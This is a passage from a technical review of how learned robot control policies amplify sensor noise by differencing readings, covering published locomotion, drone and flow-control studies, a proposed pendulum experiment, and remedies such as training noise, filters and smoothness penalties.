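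Noise on a single sensor can be enough to degrade a learned controller's performance. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) compared learned policies with simple oscillators that move a robot's joints in a fixed rhythm and use no sensors. With exact readings, SAC did better than the oscillators on most of the five simulated walking, running and swimming tasks. Its performance fell quickly when they added noise to one position reading. When they trained SAC with noise of σ = 0.2 on that reading, it learned to ignore the reading.

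The reading was therefore not essential, yet the policy trained on exact values depended on it. This dependence resembles the underdetermined weights described earlier, but it arose without differencing.

Raffin and colleagues also tested policies on a real four-legged robot with springs in its joints. The SAC policy received joint positions and velocities 60 times a second and was trained without randomisation. Its speed fell from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04 on the robot, while the oscillators' speed fell from 0.55 to 0.36. SAC's commands were already rapid and jerky in the simulator, which did not model the motors' dynamics, so jerky actions on a real machine do not prove that a policy is amplifying sensor noise.

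### A quadrotor with and without noise in training

In *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real*, Molchanov, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested on real hardware how noise during training affects a controller's performance. They trained networks in simulation to fly a small quadrotor, using its position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. A network trained with sensor and motor noise flew a figure of eight with an average position error of 0.19 metres, compared with 0.24 metres for one trained without either.

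The difference is small compared with the variation in the results. The position error of the networks had a standard deviation of 0.11 metres, and each figure comes from one selected network. Two other networks, trained with random variations of 10 and 20 per cent in the quadrotor's physical properties, had errors of 0.30 and 0.20 metres. There is no obvious reason why 10 per cent variation should produce a larger error than both 0 and 20 per cent, so differences of this size may be due to chance. Both kinds of noise were also removed together, so the extra 0.05 metres cannot be attributed to the sensors.

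The way Molchanov and colleagues selected networks could have hidden a noise problem. From five training runs, they took the two networks with the lowest position error in simulation, watched both fly in simulation, and chose the one with smoother motion and smaller oscillations. This is sensible engineering, but it excludes some of the rough policies that a study of noise would need to count.

In this experiment, the onboard software computed velocity outside the network by differencing positions that a motion-capture system measured 100 times a second. The noise gain was about 141 per second. Differencing over even a short interval is harmless when position measurements are this precise, since a position error of 0.1 millimetres would give a velocity error of only 0.014 metres per second, on flights at up to 1.6 metres per second.

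Two software changes give better evidence about noise than the comparison of errors does. Molchanov and colleagues stopped using the accelerometer to estimate velocity because it made the estimates noisier, and this noise "caused a large position offset" under the learned policy. Noise would produce such an offset if the network responded unequally to positive and negative errors, as in the earlier example of the leaning pendulum, but a constant accelerometer error could also produce one. They also removed one gyroscope filter and increased the bandwidth of another. These changes let in more noise, but it did less harm than the delay they removed, and the quadrotor oscillated much less.

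### A flow controller that did not need noise in training

The clearest contrary result comes from fluid mechanics. Vortices break away from alternate sides of a cylinder in a steady stream and increase its drag. Paris, Beneddine and Dandois (2020) trained a network to suppress them in a two-dimensional simulation, described in *Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning*. The network reads 12 pressure sensors behind the cylinder and controls two small jets, one blowing while the other sucks. Without sensor noise, it reduced the drag by 18.4 per cent.

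Paris and colleagues trained batches of 20 policies at several noise levels, including zero, and tested them all at levels up to σ = 1, where σ is a fraction of the average pressure. The policies trained without noise were slightly more robust overall than those trained with it. The next table gives the results for a policy trained without noise. The middle columns compare the noise with how much the exact pressures and the actions computed from them vary once the flow has settled.

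| Test noise σ | Sensor noise relative to signal | Action noise relative to normal action | Drag reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.4% |
| 0.05 | 3 times | 6 times | 18.1% |
| 0.1 | 6 times | 11 times | 17.8% |
| 0.5 | 25 times | 25 times | 14.2% |
| 1 | 50 times | 33 times | 13.1% |

The policy passed the noise on to its actions. At σ = 0.1, the jets' activity was almost entirely a response to noise, yet drag barely changed. An experimenter measuring wear on the jets instead of drag would have judged the policy very differently.

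The drag stayed low because of the readings the network receives. It gets only the current ones, so it cannot difference them over time. Its sensors are spread along the flow, so it can locate a passing vortex from the pattern of pressures. Comparing sensors at different places does not require dividing by a short time interval, so the factor 1/h never appears.

The flow also filters the actions, responding noticeably only to oscillations below a frequency of 0.15 in the simulation's units. The policy acts every 0.25 time units, so its actions can contain frequencies up to 2. Noise drawn independently at each step spreads evenly over that range, so only about 7.5 per cent of its variance is below 0.15. The pendulum filters rapid action noise in the same way.

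Mistakes also do little harm here, whereas a pendulum that leans too far cannot recover. When the flow controller acts wrongly, the vortices begin to return and the drag rises a little, but later actions can suppress the vortices again. Paris and colleagues credit this feedback for part of the robustness.

None of this explains why training with noise should make a policy worse. The noise-trained policies may have learned less, because every policy had the same amount of training and noisy readings make it harder to tell which actions helped. The advantage of training without noise was small, and Paris and colleagues call it unexpected. Their results are good evidence that training noise is unnecessary for this task, but they do not conflict with the differencing mechanism, because this policy did not receive past readings.

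### Why these results are hard to compare

Noise added to a measured velocity is a poor substitute for the error that differencing causes. In the pendulum example (σ = 0.001 radians, h = 0.01 seconds), differencing produces a typical speed error of 0.14 radians per second and shakes the pendulum by 0.00025 radians. If the pendulum instead had a speed sensor with independent errors of 0.14 radians per second, the noise in the action would again be about 1.0 rad/s², but the pendulum would shake by about 0.007 radians, 27 times as much. It would shake more because errors from differencing largely cancel from one step to the next, while the sensor's errors do not. A test with noisy velocities can therefore show a large loss of reward where differencing would mainly have worn out the motor.

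The noise levels are not comparable either. Rodić used one σ for all observations, whatever their units, as did Saanum and colleagues, so the same σ could be a slight error in one observation and overwhelm another. Paris and colleagues' σ was only 0.05, but that was three times the variation that the policy had to detect.

Most of the scores also ignore how rough the actions are. Xu and Tran's reward is an extreme case, since it depends only on the cart and pole staying within limits. Their laboratory tests also show that a policy can fail on hardware for reasons other than a difference in the sensors. A network trained on an accurate model of their cart was robust to disturbances, but one trained on a poor model worked in simulation and failed on the real cart.

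The table sets out what each study provides for a test of differencing.

| Study | Velocities given to the policy | History | Sensor noise varied in training | Sensor noise varied in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | x₂ only; rate of x₁ from a fixed formula | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carroll and colleagues | Joints, but not pelvis | Yes | No | No |
| Rodić | Yes | In two of four versions | Yes | Yes |
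| Saanum and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Raffin and colleagues | Yes | No | One sensor | One sensor |
| Molchanov and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, with motor noise | No, real sensors |
| Paris and colleagues | No, pressures only | No | Yes | Yes |

No study in the table gives a network only a history of positions and varies the noise in both training and testing.

### An experiment that would isolate differencing

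The pendulum is simple enough for a decisive test. An experimenter would train networks to imitate an expert that has exact measurements, with the same random gusts in every training run. Half of the networks would receive the last ten angles, and the other half would also receive an exact speed. Within each half, some would train on exact angles and some on angles with noise of σ = 0.001 radians. Since the speed sensor is always exact, noise can affect the speed term only if a network computes speed from angles.

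Each of the four groups needs perhaps 20 networks, because one network can be unusually good or bad by chance. All should have the same input scaling, optimiser and length of training, because these affect how strongly a network uses small differences. The main measurement is the noise gain of the requested action, before any motor limit. Subtracting the action that the same network requests when given the exact readings from the same run would remove any roughness that noise did not cause.

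If the theory is right about the mechanism, networks with a speed sensor should have a noise gain near 25 whether or not they trained with noise. Networks with only angles should have a much higher gain after training without noise, perhaps 1,000 or more, and training with noise should lower it towards 92, the line fit's gain. A similar loss in both groups would suggest a general sensitivity to wrong inputs.

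Retraining the networks with a shorter sampling interval would reveal how they estimate speed. With readings every 0.005 seconds, a window of 19 readings would cover the same 0.09 seconds. The noise gain would rise from 1,008 to about 2,000 for a network that estimates speed from the difference between the newest two readings, but fall from 92 to about 72 for one that fits a line through the whole window.

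Another test, which needs no retraining, is to add the same random error to all ten angles in the window at each step, instead of a different error to each. Each reading is as wrong as before, but the differences between readings are exact. The noise gain of a network that relies on the two-reading difference would fall from 1,008 to 25, a factor of 40. The factor is about 3.7 for a line fit and 1 for a network that uses only the newest angle and a speed sensor. This factor measures how much of a network's sensitivity comes from comparing its readings.

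The experimenter could then limit the motor to ±2 rad/s² and raise the noise until the pendulum falls. The earlier calculation predicts a fall near σ = 0.0039 radians for the two-reading policy and near 0.042 radians for the line fit. Repeating the experiment with reinforcement learning would show whether the result depends on having an expert to imitate, and replacing the window with a recurrent network would show whether it depends on using a fixed set of past readings.

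The theory could also be correct but unimportant in practice. Networks trained on exact angles might have noise gains near 100 because training stopped early, which would suggest that ordinary training already gives enough protection on this task. The experimenter could check whether stopping early kept the gains low by training the same networks ten times longer and measuring their noise gains again.

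## Ways to reduce the noise response and what they cost

Most remedies change how a policy is trained, either by adding noise to the simulated sensor readings or by penalising abrupt changes in action. Others filter the readings or supply a better measurement of speed. A policy that responds less to sensor noise usually also responds more slowly to real motion. Several popular methods smooth the actions in a simulator but don't reliably reduce the response to noise.

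### Choosing the noise for training

As an earlier section showed, noise in the training readings acts as a penalty on large weights, so its size determines how heavily the policy filters. The safest way to choose that size is to measure the real sensor. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) based their noise on data from ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They added uniformly distributed errors of up to 0.01 radians to the joint angles, 1.5 radians per second to the joint speeds and 0.1 metres to the measured terrain heights. The policy trained in under 20 minutes and then walked up and down stairs on the real robot without extra filtering. The noise may be only part of the reason it worked, because Rudin and colleagues also varied the friction and pushed the simulated robots, and they did not report a policy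 trained without noise.

Campanaro, De Martini and colleagues (2023) observe in *Roll-Drop* that developers often give little detail on how they chose their noise levels and do not test whether the noise was necessary.

The errors added in training must be independent from sample to sample, because a constant offset b changes the pendulum's action by only 25b, while independent noise of standard deviation σ changes it by about 1,008σ. Some walking-robot projects add a random encoder offset during training, which prepares a policy for a misaligned sensor but barely discourages it from differencing readings.

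Real errors often fall between these extremes. If each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one, the two-reading policy's noise gain is about 320 instead of 1,008. A designer who measures the standard deviation of readings from a motionless pendulum and simulates independent noise of that size would then overstate the noise in the action threefold. For this policy, the right noise level is the standard deviation of the differences between successive readings, divided by √2. For longer windows, replaying the recorded errors in the simulator is simpler.

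A recording made while the pendulum is still can also contain no trace of the encoder's error. A digital encoder at rest usually repeats the same value, so the recording has no noise, but the rounding error changes as soon as the pendulum moves. Rounding the simulated angles to the encoder's steps reproduces this error.

The simulator must also keep each reading's error unchanged as the reading moves back through the observation window, as happens on a real machine. If it draws new errors for the whole window at every step, the action is just as noisy, but its errors no longer cancel from one step to the next. With σ = 0.001 radians, the simulated pendulum would shake by about 0.007 radians instead of 0.00025. Reinforcement learning would then penalise a loss of balance that the real sensor does not cause. Adding one shared error to the whole window understates the shaking, because the shared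 error cancels just as an offset does.

### When the training noise is too large

Too much training noise makes a policy respond too weakly to real motion. A network that imitates the pendulum's expert from ten readings loses about 2 per cent of its damping when trained with noise of σ = 0.001 radians, and about three quarters at σ = 0.01. A swing then takes a little over a second to shrink to 37 per cent of its size, instead of 0.3 seconds. The penalty reduces the network's reliance on speed information, which is right for the noisy sensor in the simulator but wrong for the better one on the machine.

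In *Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning based Obstacle Avoidance for UAVs under Measurement Uncertainty*, Joshi, Kapur and Kandath (2023) trained three policies to fly a drone around obstacles, with position noise of 0, 0.1 and 1.0 metres. They tested each policy for 1,000 simulated flights at every noise level.

- The policy trained without noise succeeded in about 60 per cent of flights with exact positions and almost none at a noise level of 2 metres.
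- The policy trained with 0.1 metres succeeded in 72 per cent with exact positions and still managed 56 per cent at 3 metres.
- The policy trained with 1.0 metres almost never succeeded with exact positions. Its success rate jumped to 50 per cent when the test noise reached 0.3 metres.

Joshi and colleagues attribute the third policy's poor training scores to the difficulty of finding patterns in very noisy observations, but this does not explain why the policy needs noise to work at all. A plausible reason is that training rewarded its average behaviour over widely scattered readings, so its action at any one exact reading could be wrong. Without noise to mix that action with others, the drone can repeat the same mistake.

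The earlier Kalman filter calculation suggested that training with too much noise is less harmful than training with too little, but the reverse was true for this network. The comparison is limited because there was only one policy for each noise level. The drone model also moves at whatever velocity the policy commands, so the policy does not need to estimate speed. The experiment therefore tests the effect of noise in positions, but not the effect of differencing noisy positions.

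### Dropout during simulated flights and walks

Campanaro and colleagues developed Roll-Drop to avoid choosing noise levels. It uses dropout, a standard training technique that randomly switches off units in a network. They applied dropout to one layer of a walking policy while the simulated robot was collecting experience, and turned it off while the algorithm updated the weights. They only had to choose the probability of switching off a unit. Training worked at 0.0001 but diverged at 0.00025. With 256 units in the layer and 50 actions a second, a probability of 0.0001 means that about one unit is switched off every 0.8 seconds, for a single step.

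In simulation on mildly rough ground, with random errors of up to 25 per cent of each reading, the policy succeeded in 80 per cent of trials, while the alternatives succeeded in less than 40 per cent. The alternatives included no randomisation, random forces and ordinary dropout. The comparison omitted the obvious alternative of adding noise to the readings during training, and all the controllers used the same random seed.

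Like the random pushes discussed earlier, dropout physically moves the robot, so it gives the policy little reason to avoid differencing. This is consistent with Campanaro and colleagues' explanation that the policy learns to recover from dangerous states. Their test was also poorly suited to exposing differencing, because the policy received joint speeds and the added error was proportional to the reading, so it nearly vanished when the reading was near zero. On a real Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, the policy stood up with motor gains 25 per cent lower than in training, while the unrandomised policy could not. That trial tested an error in the model and did not vary the sensor noise.

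### Filters in front of the policy

A filter removes noise before it reaches the network, so it can help a policy that is already trained. Joshi and colleagues flew their policies on a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, and added noise of 0.1 metres to its precisely measured position. The policy trained without noise reached its target in two of five flights, but in all five with either a low-pass filter or a Kalman filter. In simulation, the policy trained with a little noise had a success rate near 70 per cent at all noise levels up to 3 metres when a filter was added.

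The filters did not help with a constant offset. With an error of 0.15 metres in every position, both policies failed all five flights. Adding random noise of 0.8 metres to the offset made both succeed every time, but with 1.3 metres, nine of ten flights failed. Added noise can help a slow drone by breaking up a repeated error, but on the pendulum it would mostly wear out the motor.

A drone of this kind also tolerates far more delay than a pendulum. Joshi and colleagues' low-pass filter has the response 3/(s² + 3s + 3). If time is in seconds, the filter delays slow signals by about one second, and a pendulum would fall long before that second had passed.

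The pendulum needs a much faster filter. Suppose an engineer adds

filtered reading = 0.818 × previous filtered reading + 0.182 × new reading

in front of the two-reading policy. The noise gain falls from 1,008 to about 136. The filter delays slow signals by 0.045 seconds, and the phase margin falls from 58 to about 41 degrees. The ten-reading line fit has a similar delay in its speed estimate but a noise gain of 92 and a phase margin of 47 degrees, partly because it leaves the newest angle unfiltered. A Kalman filter can reduce the delay further by using past actions and a model of the machine. Joshi and colleagues' version also received the drone's previous command.

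Even a mild filter changes the loop that the policy controls by delaying the sensor readings. A policy trained without the filter is tuned to readings that promptly reflect its actions, so with the delay it keeps correcting for too long and overshoots. The overshoot can produce combinations of inputs that never occurred in training. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (Li and van Kampen, 2025) cites an earlier quadrotor study in which adding a filter to an already trained policy caused oscillations that did not die away.

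Putting the filter in the simulator from the start avoids that surprise, but the next filtered reading then depends on the filter's internal values, which the policy may not receive. Designers can add these values to the policy's inputs. Li and van Kampen instead split a flight controller into two networks and filter the signal that passes between them, which removes the need for extra inputs. They assume exact measurements, so their simulations do not test the response to sensor noise.

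A filter in a noise-free simulator may also achieve nothing, because a policy with an observation history can learn to undo it. For the filter above, the rule

action = −3,988 × newest + 7,113 × previous − 3,150 × oldest

applied to three filtered readings gives exactly the same actions as the original two-reading policy, with the full noise gain of 1,008. Training on exact readings rewards this because it removes the delay. The simulator therefore needs both the filter and the noise.

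### Two kinds of smoothness penalty

Many developers penalise rough actions instead of modelling the sensor. One kind of penalty compares successive actions, and the other compares the actions for a reading and for a slightly altered copy of it:

penalty on successive actions = (action now − next action)²

penalty on perturbed inputs = (action for the readings − action for the readings + error)²

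Penalizing the squared change in action between consecutive steps barely constrains the noise response when sensor readings are exact, because policies with very different noise gains can take the same actions. When the pendulum leans 0.02 radians and is falling outward at 0.1 radians per second, the correct action changes by only about 0.045 rad/s² from one step to the next, so the penalty is 0.002.

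The second penalty measures the noise response directly. With independent errors of 0.001 radians, it averages 1.0 for the two-reading policy and 0.008 for the ten-reading line fit. For a linear policy, it equals σ² times the square of the noise gain, the same penalty that training noise produces. Unlike in training with noise, the policy still controls the simulated machine using exact readings.

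The first penalty becomes useful once the simulator contains sensor noise, because the two-reading policy's action then jumps by about 1.7 at each step, raising its penalty from 0.002 to about 3.0.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021) warned in *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* that a smooth policy does not guarantee a smooth sequence of actions. Their method adds a second network that, at each step, sets the probability of repeating the last action instead of following the original policy. On simulated driving and Atari games, this greatly reduced unnecessary switching between actions with almost no loss of score. However, those tasks have only a few possible actions, and repeating an old action on a pendulum would add delay.

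Penalties also need a weight, which developers usually find by trial and error. Li and van Kampen derive a limit on the change between successive actions from how fast the aircraft's control surfaces can move. Their algorithm raises the weight when the change exceeds this limit and lowers it otherwise. In simulation, penalising these changes improved smoothness and tracking. The penalty protects the actuator from abrupt commands that the policy produces even without noise, but when training uses exact measurements, it does not determine how strongly the policy responds to sensor noise.

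### CAPS, L2C2 and a 2026 redesign

In 2021, Mysore and colleagues combined both kinds of penalty in a method called Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS). One term penalises the difference between successive actions. The other draws a nearby state from a Gaussian distribution of fixed width around the current state and penalises the difference between the policy's actions in the two states. If that width matches the sensor noise and each reading gets its own error, the second term is the penalty needed for the pendulum. Its drawback is that it applies everywhere, including in states where a good policy has to change its action sharply.

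Kobayashi's L2C2 (2022), or locally Lipschitz continuous constraint, adapts the width to the motion. It chooses a test point

test point = current state + ε × (next state − current state)

where each input has its own random ε between −1 and 1. The penalty asks for similar actions across the region that the machine crosses in one step, and leaves the policy free to act differently outside it. Several later humanoid projects adopted a simpler version with one ε for all inputs.

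This simplification matters a great deal for a policy that differences positions. In the pendulum example, both readings will next change by roughly 0.001 radians. With a separate ε for each, the test point typically changes the two-reading policy's action by 0.58 rad/s². With a shared ε, the two readings move together, as they do in real motion, and the action changes by only 0.03 rad/s², so the shared version hardly penalises differencing. Both versions also lose their effect when the pendulum stands still in a noise-free simulator, because the next state then equals the current one, although a real sensor is just as noisy at rest.

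Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, found that the original L2C2 barely smoothed anything, and traced this to three flaws in how it computed the penalty. The first concerns the weight, which is

weight = λ / (m^η + ν)

where m is the largest ε in magnitude, and λ and ν are constants. The original used η = 1. With 100 inputs, m averages 0.99, so almost every test point received the smallest possible weight. The redesign sets η in proportion to the number of inputs, to about 0.9 times that number with the published settings, which raises the average weight roughly tenfold.

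The second flaw affected the policies that needed smoothing most. During training, a policy chooses its action at random around a mean, and L2C2 compares the two probability distributions. The original measure, the Hellinger distance, cannot exceed 1. If the pendulum policy's random variation is 0.1 rad/s², an action change of 0.58 already gives a squared distance of 0.985, so slightly smaller weights hardly lower the penalty. Kobayashi and Yamanaka replaced it with a form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which keeps growing. For probabilities p and q of the same action, they average

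ln(p/q) + q/p − 1

The third change replaces the average penalty over a batch of data with a formula that emphasises the largest penalties:

T × ln(sum of e^(penalty/T))

where T is the batch's average penalty.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested the redesign on three simulated machines with two learning algorithms and 20 random seeds, adding Gaussian noise of 0.01 to the observations only in the final tests. The redesign gave smoother actions in all six cases and higher rewards in five. Adding any single change to the original helped little, but removing one from the full redesign clearly worsened the results. An alternative penalty on the policy's slopes at a single point left one machine shaking under noise, which they attribute to the tiny region the penalty covers. In a separate test, stronger smoothing slowed a four-legged "ant" that earns reward for speed.

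In ten trials of a fixed series of commands on a real Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot, the policy trained with the penalty tracked commands about as accurately as the ordinary policy, with significantly lower joint speeds, torques and energy use. With no pauses between commands and twice the sideways speed, the robot fell under the ordinary policy but kept walking under the smoothed one. The simpler L2C2 did worse than no penalty. These are good results for smooth walking, but the trials did not vary the sensor noise or separate its effect from that of a gentler gait.

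### Aligning actions with predictions

Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, object that CAPS and L2C2 both invent test points that the machine may never reach. Their method, ASAP, treats two states as similar if both could have followed the same previous state. An extra output of the network predicts the next action from the current state. The loss then includes

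(action now − action predicted one step earlier)²

and a similar term that trains the predictor. A further term, borrowed from a 2024 variant of CAPS called Grad-CAPS, penalises changes of direction in the action:

((next − 2 × current + previous) / (tanh(next − previous) + small constant))²

The table gives average results for two simulated walking robots trained with PPO. The roughness score multiplies each frequency in the action by its strength, so a lower score means smoother actions.

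| Method | Hopper reward | Hopper roughness | Walker reward | Walker roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2,902 | 1.709 | 2,654 | 1.764 |
| CAPS | 2,362 | 0.281 | 2,179 | 0.565 |
| L2C2 | 2,345 | 1.344 | 2,014 | 1.686 |
| Grad-CAPS | 2,737 | 0.193 | 1,967 | 0.342 |
| ASAP | 2,691 | 0.179 | 3,128 | 0.345 |

The rewards varied widely, with standard deviations of about 900 to 1,200, so small differences between them mean little. L2C2's poor results are consistent with Kobayashi and Yamanaka's diagnosis. Most of ASAP's improvement comes from the borrowed term, which alone lowered the hopper's roughness from 1.709 to 0.241. Adding the alignment term lowered it further to 0.179.

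Whether the alignment term reduces the noise response depends on the randomness in the simulator. With exact readings and no other randomness, two pendulum angles determine the third, so the predictor can match the next action perfectly and the penalty falls to zero, however large the policy's noise gain is. With sensor noise of 0.001 radians, the error in the newest reading is unpredictable and adds at least 0.53 to the two-reading policy's penalty.

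Kwak and Hwang added observation noise in a second set of tests on four simulated robot tasks. For an arm reaching for a target, ASAP lowered roughness by 31 per cent and the average position error from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres. When the arm had to lift a cube, roughness fell by 60 per cent, but the spread of rewards doubled. They think the penalty restricted exploration, so that the controller did not learn the task properly in some training runs. They did not test ASAP on a real robot.

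### A filter inside the network

LipsNet++ (Song et al., 2025) builds the filter into the policy. Its first part splits the observations into frequencies, scales them with learned weights and recombines them. The second part computes the action, with a penalty on that part's Jacobian. The policy thus addresses noise and an over-sensitive control rule separately, much as an engineer designs a filter and a feedback law separately.

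A learned filter will not reliably remove high frequencies if it is trained on exact readings. A pendulum's exact readings contain almost no high frequencies, so the reward hardly depends on how the filter treats them. Training therefore has to include noise or a penalty on the filter's gain. Kobayashi and Yamanaka object that networks with such filters need more computation for every action, which can be a problem on a small onboard computer. The training penalties add no computation per action, because they leave the finished network's structure unchanged.

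### Measuring or estimating speed separately

A good speed sensor removes the need for differencing. If the pendulum had one with random errors of 0.01 rad/s, the speed term would add 0.07 rad/s² of noise to the action, compared with 1.0 rad/s² for the two-reading difference, and the sensor would add no delay.

Many speed signals are much worse than that. The joint-speed errors that Rudin and colleagues simulated have a standard deviation of about 0.87 radians per second, while differencing their noisy joint angles at the policy's 50 readings a second would give only 0.41. The motor's electronics may compute the speed signal by differencing positions over a very short interval, so a designer should compare the signal's noise with that of a simple estimate before relying on it.

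Another option is to train a separate network to estimate velocity. Campanaro and colleagues' A1 has no direct measurement of its body velocity, so they trained a small network to estimate it and to detect which feet were on the ground. The simulator provides the exact velocity as a training target. Because the estimator is separate, an engineer can measure its noise gain and delay in isolation, which is difficult when the policy estimates velocity internally.

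The estimator still has to train on noisy readings, because with exact readings the most accurate estimators include the high-order differences described earlier, which amplify noise. The policy should also train with the estimator's output, since a policy trained only on exact velocities has not learned to compensate for the estimator's delay.

### Perturbing torques to prepare for a wrong model

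Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, address errors in the model of the robot. Developers usually prepare for these by varying the simulator's masses, friction and similar settings. Cha and colleagues show that every such change has the same effect on the motion as adding some extra torque that depends on the robot's state. They therefore add the torque directly:

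extra torque = limit × tanh(output of a random network)

The network receives the robot's state and has two layers of 32 units. Its weights are redrawn at random each episode and never trained, so the policy trains on a different faulty robot every time, including ones with kinds of friction that the simulator cannot represent. The resulting policies walked on TOCABI, a 180 cm, 100 kg humanoid, without further training.

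This method has the same purpose as the random gain changes that improved stability margins in Venkataraman and Seiler's experiments, but it covers a wider range of errors. Like random pushes, it does not train the policy to lower its noise gain, so developers have to add sensor noise separately.

### The remedies side by side

The hardware trials in the table measured success, smoothness or energy use, but not how much of the action came from sensor noise.

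| Remedy | What it penalises or changes | Added delay | Noise statistics needed | Evidence on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise in training | Variance that noise causes in the action | Learned; grows with the noise | Yes, size and correlation | ANYmal climbed stairs (Rudin and colleagues); drone succeeded in 5 of 5 flights, against 2 of 5 without training noise (Joshi and colleagues) |
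| Roll-Drop | Recovery from disturbed actions | None directly | No | A1 stood with altered motor gains (Campanaro and colleagues) |
| Filter before the policy | High frequencies in the readings | Fixed; 0.045 s in the pendulum example | Yes, to set the bandwidth | Drone improved from 2 to 5 of 5 flights (Joshi and colleagues) |
| Penalty on successive actions | Changes in action on training paths | Can slow sharp responses | No | Simulation only (Li and van Kampen) |
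| Penalty on perturbed inputs | Response to small input errors | Learned; grows with the penalty | Helpful for setting the width | Smoother, more efficient walking on a Go2 (Kobayashi and Yamanaka) |
| ASAP | Unpredictable part of the action, and changes of direction | Can slow sharp responses | No, but the simulator needs noise | Simulation only (Kwak and Hwang) |
| Separate speed estimator | Error of the speed estimate | Measurable by itself | Yes, for its training | Part of the A1 controller, not tested separately (Campanaro and colleagues) |
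| Torque perturbation | Sensitivity to errors in the model | None directly | No | TOCABI walked without retraining (Cha and colleagues) |
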